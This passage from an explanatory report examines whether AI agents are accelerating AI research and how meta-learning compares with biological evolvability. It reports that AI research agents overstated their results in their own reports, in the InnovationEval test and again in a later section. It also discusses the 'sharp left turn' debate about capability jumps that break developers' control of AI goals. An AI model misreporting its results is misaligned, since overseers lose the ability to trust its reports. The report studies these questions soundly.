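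The best agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the agent's method would have raised it to 43. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and both overstated their results in their reports. However, the human method is a high bar because it is a published success in a field where most ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either.

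*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with no target score. Agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer it, and the paper's authors graded the result. In both cases, the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the question, and the graders rejected the agents' work.

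### Evidence from inside AI companies

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

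The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

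In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't check most of this reasoning. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

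The public data also fit more than one pattern. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, from released models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well, in which case part of the apparent doubling is a one-off gain. Progress is faster under both readings, but neither shows by itself that the rate is still rising.

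OpenAI published its own figures on its AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026) on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

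METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides cleaner evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomized experiment, though on a single task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Those assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI.

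### How both findings can be true

InnovationEval tests agents on their own, while the company figures measure people working with agents. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week coding, running and debugging experiments, and 20% deciding what to try. If agents make the experimental work ten times as fast, a week's work takes 28% of a week. The researcher then gets about 3.6 times as much done, even if the agents don't help decide what to try.

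METR's own findings fit this explanation. It reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Companies can also use unreleased models and far more computing than outside testers can afford. As in the speedrun, many small improvements may add up to fast progress.

Measures of activity can exaggerate how much AI agents raise productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

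### The bottleneck argument

The same arithmetic suggests a limit. If agents did the researcher's coding and experiments instantly, the other 20% of the work would still take as long as before, so output could rise only fivefold. In general, if AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and people must still do the rest, output rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built this limit into a forecasting model in early 2026. Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold gain, and automating 99% gives at most a hundredfold gain. The last few tasks therefore matter most. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks has more than sixty kinds, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

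Computing power is the other bottleneck. New ideas for training large models have to be tested, and adding more agents produces more ideas but no more chips to test them on. Small tests use less computing power, but they can misidentify the best idea, as they often did in architecture search.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate and works backward. If progress has doubled despite these bottlenecks, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

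The calculation has three steps. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total to four, with compute still contributing one, means that algorithms must contribute three. Cotra allows for uncertainty and says that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Next, finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

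$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly ten, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every calendar day, and notes that staff informally report about twelve.

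That would be a large change in a short time. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely.

The estimate also depends heavily on its starting point. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, which METR also considers plausible, the first two steps give a labor speedup of only about 2.6. By Kwa's formula, a tenfold speedup is possible only if at most a tenth of researchers' former work still needs people. So small a share is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone, unless those contributions took up little of researchers' time.

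Those who expect further acceleration reply that neither bottleneck is fixed. Better models take over more of the remaining tasks. Agents can also get more from the same chips by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing experiments more carefully. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

The last point depends on how large the experiments have to be. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily labor can replace computing. They found that labor could easily replace computing if they counted total computing, but hardly at all if they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models.

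Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### When gains compound

Progress in software can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far, is greater than 1. Suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so software still improves, but at a declining percentage rate.

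Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. METR's finding doesn't establish whether $r$ is above 1, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing throughout the period, and people still did part of the research. The value of $r$ could also fall over time as the best ideas run out.

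Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by several years. Kwa's model put 99% automation at around 2032. In November 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

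## How the range of tasks limits learning to learn

An outer loop learns only from the tasks in its meta-training, so the way of learning it finds may not help with other tasks. How much it helps depends on what the old and new tasks have in common. People who forecast compounding progress assume that a better way of learning will keep helping as the tasks change.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He and William Macready extended this to search algorithms in 1997. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

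For example, if three inputs, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1, there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. Whatever it sees, two of the eight labelings fit, one with C labeled 0 and one with C labeled 1. If A and B are both 0, the full labeling could be 000 or 001. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all eight labelings, every learner is therefore right half the time, whether it copies the majority, does the opposite or flips a coin. The same argument works for any number of inputs, as long as the test covers only inputs the learner has not seen.

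The search version concerns finding the lowest value of an unknown function. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that heads downhill does no better than one that heads uphill, provided that neither checks the same point twice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, traces both results to one formula. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{expected performance of } A = \sum_{f} P(f)\,\Phi(A, f)$$

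where $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$ and $\Phi(A, f)$ is algorithm $A$'s performance on it. If every problem is equally likely, the sum is the same for all algorithms. Otherwise, an algorithm does well if it suits the problems that come up often.

An outer loop that learns which algorithm to use does not get around this. Cross-validation, a standard method, is a simple example. It tests several algorithms on held-out data and picks the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the most errors. Over all possible problems, the two do equally well.

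The theorem also holds for averages over task distributions. Some distributions over the eight labelings give more probability to 000, and others give more to 001. If we weight all distributions equally, these differences cancel out and each labeling has an average probability of one in eight, so any fixed learning rule is right half the time.

Meta-training on earlier tasks from the same distribution helps only when a task repeats. After one task with the labeling 000, the probability that the next task is also 000 rises to two in nine, because some distributions contain few tasks. The other seven labelings each have a probability of one in nine, so the outer loop can't predict which new task will come next. With 20 inputs there are over a million labelings, and a repeat is very unlikely.

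### Real tasks are not random

The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short description. At most one in 524,288 random binary strings has a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that trained networks could greatly compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets.

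Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favor simple patterns. GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as their complexity rose, and even untrained language models favored simple sequences. Small image networks did well on tables of data, such as airline delays, that the researchers had rearranged into meaningless pictures. They conclude that the theorems are not an argument against automating machine learning.

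Wolpert had already objected that showing that problems are not uniform doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm also has to suit the problems that do occur. Goldblum and colleagues partly meet this objection by showing that the data and the networks share a preference for simplicity.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on everything. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a common version, which is that every learner fails on some distribution of data. An outer loop can only improve performance on some tasks at the expense of others, which does no harm if the others never come up. Ordinary networks already favor simple patterns, so an outer loop has to find more specific structure to improve on them, and the more specific the structure, the fewer tasks are likely to have it.

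### A learned step size

This trade-off appears even when the outer loop learns a single number. Suppose each task is to minimize the loss $hx^2/2$, where $h$ sets how steep the curve is and differs from task to task. The gradient is $hx$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha h x = (1 - \alpha h)\,x$$

Each step multiplies the error by $|1 - \alpha h|$. A small step size $\alpha$ converges slowly on shallow curves, and a large one overshoots on steep ones. If the curvature $h$ ranges from $h_{\min}$ to $h_{\max}$, the step size that minimizes the worst-case factor is $2/(h_{\min} + h_{\max})$, which shrinks the error at the same rate at both extremes.

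| Range of $h$ | Best fixed step size | Error left after each step, worst case | Steps to cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.4 | 20% | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 14 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.286 | 71% | 21 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.0198 | 98% | 346 |

The more the tasks differ, the less a shared step size helps. A step size that suits one range of tasks can also fail badly outside that range. With a step size of 0.4 and $h = 6$, each step multiplies the size of the error by 1.4, so the error is 111 times as large after 14 steps. A step size of 0.286 prevents this growth, but tasks with $h$ between 2 and 3 can then take nine steps instead of five.

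Once the outer loop has found the best step size for a range, more tasks from that range can't improve it. A more flexible learning rule could still do better. After one step, it could calculate $h$ from the change in the gradient and jump straight to the minimum. But this works only because every loss in the example is a parabola. The flexible rule is faster because it relies on more of what the tasks share.

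Learned optimizers have a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. Celo2 transferred to unexpectedly large models partly because its designers let the user set the overall step size.

### How many tasks a learner needs

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how many tasks are enough to learn a bias that transfers to new tasks. A learner's bias is the set of solutions it considers. For example, a useful bias for recognizing handwritten characters would contain only solutions that ignore small rotations, because these don't change which character it is. Baxter assumed that all tasks come from one fixed distribution, and that the learner sees $n$ tasks with $m$ examples of each.

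For a neural network that learns features shared by all the tasks, Baxter showed that the number of tasks needed grows at most in proportion to $b$, a measure of how complex the possible sets of features are. The number of examples needed per task is at most of the order

$$m = O\!\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of examples needed by a learner that already knows the right features. The tasks share the cost of finding the features, but each one still has to pay for its own details.

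Suppose $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 1,000, and ignore the constant factors. A single task then takes 1,020 examples. Each task takes 120 examples when there are ten tasks, 30 when there are 100, and 21 when there are 1,000. Going from one task to 100 saves 990 examples per task, and adding more tasks can save at most ten more.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, so it requires more tasks than a learner may need in practice. The general theorem requires at least 6,400 tasks to keep the average error on new tasks within ten percentage points of the error on the training tasks. Chalmers's evolved learning rules transferred well after about 20 tasks, though those tasks were very simple. The guarantee applies only to new tasks from the same distribution, and only on average. If the average error is 2%, up to a tenth of the new tasks could have errors of 20% or more.

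### From memorizing tasks to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested what a network does when it has too few tasks, which Baxter's theory doesn't describe. They made each task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. A transformer received labeled examples from one task and had to label the next image.

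When meta-trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which known task it was facing. It began to learn new tasks only when meta-training included at least 8,192 tasks. It could then also learn from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in meta-training. After 99 examples, it labeled 62% of the pictures correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent and 10% for guessing. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached only 19%.

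Networks with more memory for what they had learned from the examples also did better, and the amount of memory predicted performance better than the number of weights did. An LSTM reached only 28% on the clothing pictures.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a simpler problem in which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 examples. Each example had eight inputs and one answer, the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise. The researchers compared the transformer with two ideal methods. One considers only the lists used in training and averages them according to how well they fit the examples. The other, ridge regression, allows for any list.

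With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method that knows only those tasks, and did poorly on new ones. With 32,768, it did about as well as ridge regression. More examples of the same tasks made the transformer worse at new tasks when the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and better when it was above.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length. This is encouraging because the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities would grow much faster, at an exponential rate. The threshold was also lower for a smaller network and for networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, although the penalty made performance worse. A penalty on connections also helped development go beyond its past targets in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulated insects.

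The result complicates the argument that meta-training leads to Bayesian inference over the training tasks. For any finite set of tasks, memorizing them gives the lowest training loss. A network that learns new tasks has therefore not reached the best solution to its training problem.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but the solution becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A general method is simpler, so networks tend to learn it when there are many tasks. Longer training gives more weight to the small advantage in accuracy from memorizing, and a network can switch from the general method back to memorizing.

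Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Their transformer predicted sequences of ten symbols, where the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it. Each task was a different set of probabilities. Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the tasks because the circuit for memorizing formed first. Between the thresholds, it learned a general method but later lost it. Above the higher threshold, it kept the general method, apparently because it couldn't store so many tasks. When the number of tasks was below the higher threshold, halving the gap made the general method last about four times as long.

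Running the outer loop for longer can therefore make the learner it produces less general. Raventós and colleagues saw no such loss of generality above their threshold when they trained a small network four times as long, but this doesn't rule out a loss with even longer training.

### Variety as well as number

A model trained on many similar tasks may still learn a narrow method. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the training tasks were. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was at most about 120 degrees, transformers did well on new tasks within the training range and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did well in every direction.

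Goddard and colleagues describe this as generalizing to the entire space from part of it. But in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees, so the transformers needed training on nearly the whole space. With few examples, networks trained on a narrow range did better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method. As with the step size, they learned faster because their training built in more assumptions about the task.

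Recent work on AI agents shows a similar pattern. An agent can practice many tasks in a single environment, such as an app with its own tools. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding environments improved agents fastest, followed by adding tasks within them, then collecting more attempts. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. DiscoRL's learning rule also improved with more varied environments.

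But adding environments can also make agents perform worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), agents succeeded on 66.3% of tasks of familiar kinds after training in 40 environments, and on 42.1% after training in 160. On unfamiliar kinds, success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment supplied the same number of training samples, so a shortage of practice in each one doesn't explain the decline. Training on a selected set of environments, with less than a fifth of the data, worked better than training on all of them.

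Tasks also have to vary in the right way. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes robots that practiced with one object in up to 16 different scenes. Their success in new scenes rose by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With new objects, both methods at first made the robots perform worse than before this training, and only one method recovered as the number of scenes grew. Performance with new objects improved more when the robots practiced with more objects.

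### The ceiling

For a fixed task distribution, the outer loop can at most find the best possible learner. In Binz and colleagues' insect example, a learner estimates a species' average length from three specimens. Using the plain average of the three gives a typical error of 1.15 centimeters. The best possible learner, which knows exactly how lengths vary across species, has a typical error of 1.08 centimeters. Meta-training on a million more species would not reduce this error, because it comes from having only three specimens. Baxter's $a$, the number of examples a learner needs even when it already has the right bias, is the same kind of limit.

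A learner that has not yet learned all the structure its tasks share can still improve with a better outer loop, more memory or a more flexible inner loop. After that, it can get better at learning from the same amount of data only if it trains on tasks that share other structure. For a learner that predicts the lengths of insects, a thousand more species would not help, but data on how length relates to diet or climate might.

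Such tasks are hard to supply. Miconi generated families of tasks at random because researchers had relatively few for meta-reinforcement learning. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of generated environments, concludes that the gains from adding environments level off quickly unless they are also diverse. An outer loop that creates its own tasks can delay this leveling off only as long as its generator keeps producing tasks that differ in useful ways.

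## Where the comparison with biological evolvability holds and fails

Meta-trained networks and Kouvaris and colleagues' simulated insects overfitted for much the same reason, too little variety in their past tasks. So the comparison between evolution and meta-learning has some substance, but only parts of it rest on mathematical results.

| Biology | Machine learning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype-phenotype map | Meta-parameters | Formal for simple gene networks, otherwise loose |
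| Changing environments | Task distribution | Loose |
| Selection over generations | Outer loop | Formal in one model, looser for selection among lineages |
| Learning within a lifetime | Inner loop | Formal in the same model |
| Organisms altering their surroundings | Generated environments | Loose |

The comparison between gene networks and neural networks comes from the learning-theory account of evolution, in which selection changes the connections between genes as associative learning changes those between neurons. The equations in that account leave out parts of real development, such as protein folding and cell movement. The comparison between environments and task distributions is weaker. A meta-learning outer loop can draw thousands of tasks from one distribution and average the results, while a lineage goes through a single series of environments, some of which never return.

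The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives the match between selection and the outer loop. In Grimmer's model, a lineage follows a noisy version of gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) on the logarithm of fitness. Grimmer then supposes that any failure at a task may kill a young animal. If $p_n$ is its chance of surviving step $n$ of childhood, then

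$$\log F = \sum_n \log p_n$$

where $F$ is fitness. This is the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that scores the learner at every step instead of only at the end. The difference matters. An animal with survival chances of 80%, 90% and 99% over three steps ends up more skilled than one with 90%, 92% and 94%, but it has a 71% chance of reaching adulthood, compared with 78% for the other.

Selection among whole lineages, as in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, fits the comparison less well, because a lineage only survives or dies, which provides much less information than a measured loss. Grimmer's result also concerns the direction in which a lineage moves and does not establish how many lives each step requires.

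### What selection can learn

The strongest formal link is Leslie Valiant's theory of which biological mechanisms can evolve in a realistic time. In *Evolvability* (2009), Valiant uses the term evolvability differently from Wagner and Altenberg. He calls a class of possible targets evolvable if mutation and selection can reach any target in it with feasible resources.

Suppose a cell should make a certain protein under some combinations of conditions and not under others. Write $f(x)$ for the best response to combination $x$, either +1 or −1, and $r(x)$ for the cell's actual response. Its performance is

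$$\text{Perf}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)\,r(x)]$$

where $D$ gives the frequency of each combination. A cell that responds correctly 90% of the time scores 0.8. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants on a limited sample of experiences. If some mutants do clearly better than the current version, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that does about equally well survives. A class is evolvable if this process gets close to a score of 1 from any starting point, and the generations, mutants and experiences required grow only as a polynomial (such as the square or cube) in the number of conditions and the accuracy demanded.

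Selection in this model depends only on the total score, not on which experiences went badly or why. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this makes evolution equivalent to learning from correlations, a result that *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes. Such a learner may choose any function $\phi$ and ask for the average of $\phi(x)f(x)$, but it gets only an approximate answer and never sees an individual case.

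One direction of the proof is simple, because performance is itself a correlation. The other requires showing that evolution can simulate the learner's queries. A mutation adds a trace of $\phi$ to the organism's behavior. If the correlation is high enough, performance rises and the mutation spreads; otherwise, a version without the trace survives. The genome accumulates the answers to the queries one at a time until they determine a good response.

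A rule that requires several conditions to hold together can evolve because requiring only some of them already reduces errors. Suppose a cell should respond only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, and every combination is equally common. A cell that always responds is wrong seven-eighths of the time. Requiring only condition 1 reduces this to three-eighths. Even requiring only an irrelevant fourth condition instead reduces it to half, and evolution can remove that requirement later.

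Parity rules, which call for a response when an odd number of conditions in some hidden set hold, cannot evolve. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so a guess that is wrong about one condition scores no better than one that is wrong about all of them. With 50 conditions there are about 10<sup>15</sup> such rules, and no function can have a correlation above 0.1 with as many as 100 of them, so a learner that detects only correlations above 0.1 might need 10 trillion questions. A learner that sees individual cases can find the rule by solving equations, using not many more than 50 cases. Valiant acknowledges that parity may look biologically unnatural, and replies that the theory predicts this.

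### Slower than gradients

In evolution, a mutation has to occur before selection can act on its effects. A gradient calculation gives the effect of a small change in every weight at once, and takes a few times as much computation as testing one change. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) analyzes an organism that responds when a weighted sum of $n$ conditions is positive. Each mutation tilts the weights slightly in one of $2(n-1)$ directions. With 100 conditions and a target of 95% correct responses, the paper's guarantee allows about 248,000 generations with 199 candidates in each, counting the unchanged version. This is the worst case, and most runs would probably need far fewer generations. But each small step still takes about 200 tests where one gradient calculation would be enough, and the ratio grows with the number of weights. A large population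 runs its tests in parallel, so the extra tests mainly require more organisms and add less time.

Learning from gradients also has a limit, because a gradient averaged over many examples carries almost no information about which parity rule is correct. Only a learner that can use individual cases, such as an AI agent that reads the records of its failed tasks, avoids this limit.

What can evolve under the theory also depends on the kind of feedback. Graded feedback widens the range, but Feldman showed that always selecting the best mutants, instead of any beneficial one, does not. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) found that if selection responds to the square of an organism's error, a large class of evolutionary processes can improve without setbacks. It is uncertain how well any of this describes real populations.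 Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated the model on six classes of rules, call it largely untested empirically.

Kanade and colleagues also proved that every evolvable class remains evolvable when the best response keeps changing, provided the change is slow enough. In their construction, the organism's behavior depends mostly on its last good solution, while a small part of it tests the current target. Once these tests have given enough answers, a new solution replaces the old one and the search restarts.

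The guaranteed speeds are low. For "all of these conditions" rules, with a target of 95% correct responses and all combinations equally common, the best response can change in about one case in 14,400 per generation, regardless of the number of conditions. For a weighted sum of 100 conditions, it can change in about one case in 248,000. If the conditions vary by different, unknown amounts, a second algorithm still works, but its guaranteed speed is only about one case in 230 billion. Real populations may tolerate much faster change, since these are only the speeds the proofs cover.

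In these results, evolution keeps up with a moving target but does not get better at following it. The model fixes the possible mutations and their probabilities in advance, so it describes an inner loop without an outer one. The closest Valiant comes to an outer loop is "evolvable target pursuit", in which circuits that evolved for one purpose become inputs for later ones. Complex mechanisms can then evolve in stages if each stage is useful by itself. Valiant expects such mechanisms to be modular because evolution can only produce small pieces. Wagner and Altenberg had stressed the reverse, that modularity helps organisms evolve.

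### How evolution and engineering differ

Natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future usefulness. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, selection favored the ability to switch forms later only because the researchers replaced lineages that failed. AI has an advantage here because designers can put later learning directly into the outer loop's objective, as MAML does. But the advantage is limited to what they measure. Learned optimizers trained on short unrolls took steps that were too small for long runs, and the coding agents with the best scores often did not produce the best descendants.

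Evolution can change how variation arises, because mutation rates, DNA repair and development all depend on genes. Most outer loops in AI stay as people wrote them, which is a disadvantage, though hyperagents are a partial exception. But evolved changes to these mechanisms aren't always improvements. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) describes Avida programs that evolved at high mutation rates and became robust, meaning that mutations disrupted them less. In a simple environment, robustness tended to slow the early stages of adaptation. Robustness can help proteins adapt, however. In a 2020 experiment by Zheng, Guo and Wagner, which Li and colleagues summarize in their review of synthetic approaches to evolution, yellow fluorescent proteins became more robust under strong selection and then evolved a new color more quickly.

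Inheritance also seems to favor biology. Every organism starts with structure that its ancestors accumulated over billions of years, while many AI systems start from random weights. This disadvantage is smaller than it seems because developers keep the code, data and methods from earlier systems, and human text contains much of what people have learned. Grimmer estimates that a line of human ancestors hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments, and current models are trained on trillions. A single training run can therefore use more language than a human lineage heard, though most of what the lineage heard left no trace in its genes.

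Organisms alter the environments that select them, as beavers do by building dams. Grimmer compares this with Clune's proposal to generate training environments automatically. Biological environments are more varied, since every species is part of the environment of others and all of them keep evolving. Most AI systems still train on tasks that people chose or collected. But a designer can filter generated tasks for difficulty and usefulness, whereas nothing in nature ensures that an altered habitat will be a good place to learn.

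AI's biggest advantage over biological evolution is that people and programs can edit code deliberately and copy it immediately. A mutation that raises reproduction by 1% takes roughly 2,800 generations to spread through a population of a million asexual organisms, whereas a software fix can reach every copy of a program in one update. An agent that edits code can also read an error message and change the faulty line, so it isn't limited to the total score in Valiant's model. But fast copying spreads mistakes just as quickly and can eliminate alternatives. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained much less when it kept no archive of older agents.

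### What the human leap implies

Human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much biological evolution. Some AI safety researchers, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have used this as an analogy for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that breaks its developers' methods for controlling its goals. In the analogy, evolution is a slow outer loop that produced a much faster inner loop, the human brain, and AI training could do the same.

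In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human leap in capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species accumulates improvements mainly through its genes. Culture gave humans another way to accumulate them. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what those updates add, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution, which gets one update per generation.

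The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If culture preserved only one part in 10 million, it would still be about 100 times as fast. The brain had been doing all this learning long before culture could preserve much of it, so the leap drew on learning that was already happening.

AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing into a few large training runs and keep the results. They often retrain from scratch, but Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing that work perfectly would add little. Pope still thinks progress could be rapid if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects either to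 be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that explaining one transition does not make evolution irrelevant to every forecast. If it did, people would have to discard most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but a past case is weaker evidence when its main cause is missing from the case being forecast.

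Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome with the code that defines a learning system, and a human lifetime with its training. But he disagrees with Pope about what made culture powerful. He argues that people must select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data. Over the past 100,000 years, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains.

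On this view, the process that drove the human leap is still running, so the leap was more than a one-time release of a stored advantage. An AI system that could judge its own ideas in any field and permanently build on the good ones might start a similar process. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not yet do this to any significant degree, and expected the change to take longer than a single training run.

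*A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) tries to reconcile the two positions through "optimization slack", such as the learning lost with each generation before culture. Much of the remaining disagreement is about judgment. Pope treats new data as a main source of new abilities. Byrnes compares data to fuel and judgment to the engine and steering wheel, because judgment determines which data to collect and what to conclude from them. Judgment can also improve with practice, even where nobody can check the answers.

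Later systems support part of each argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun propose changes, select the ones that work and build on them, so they complete Byrnes's cycle on tasks with a reliable score. They also record their results as they go, so there is no large amount of lost learning for a later breakthrough to recover. But agents overstated their findings when they had to judge open-ended research for themselves, as in InnovationEval.

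### Whether evolution has sped itself up

Neither explanation of the human leap involves evolvability. Culture bypassed genetic evolution rather than speeding it up. Any evidence that evolvability has sped up evolution has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

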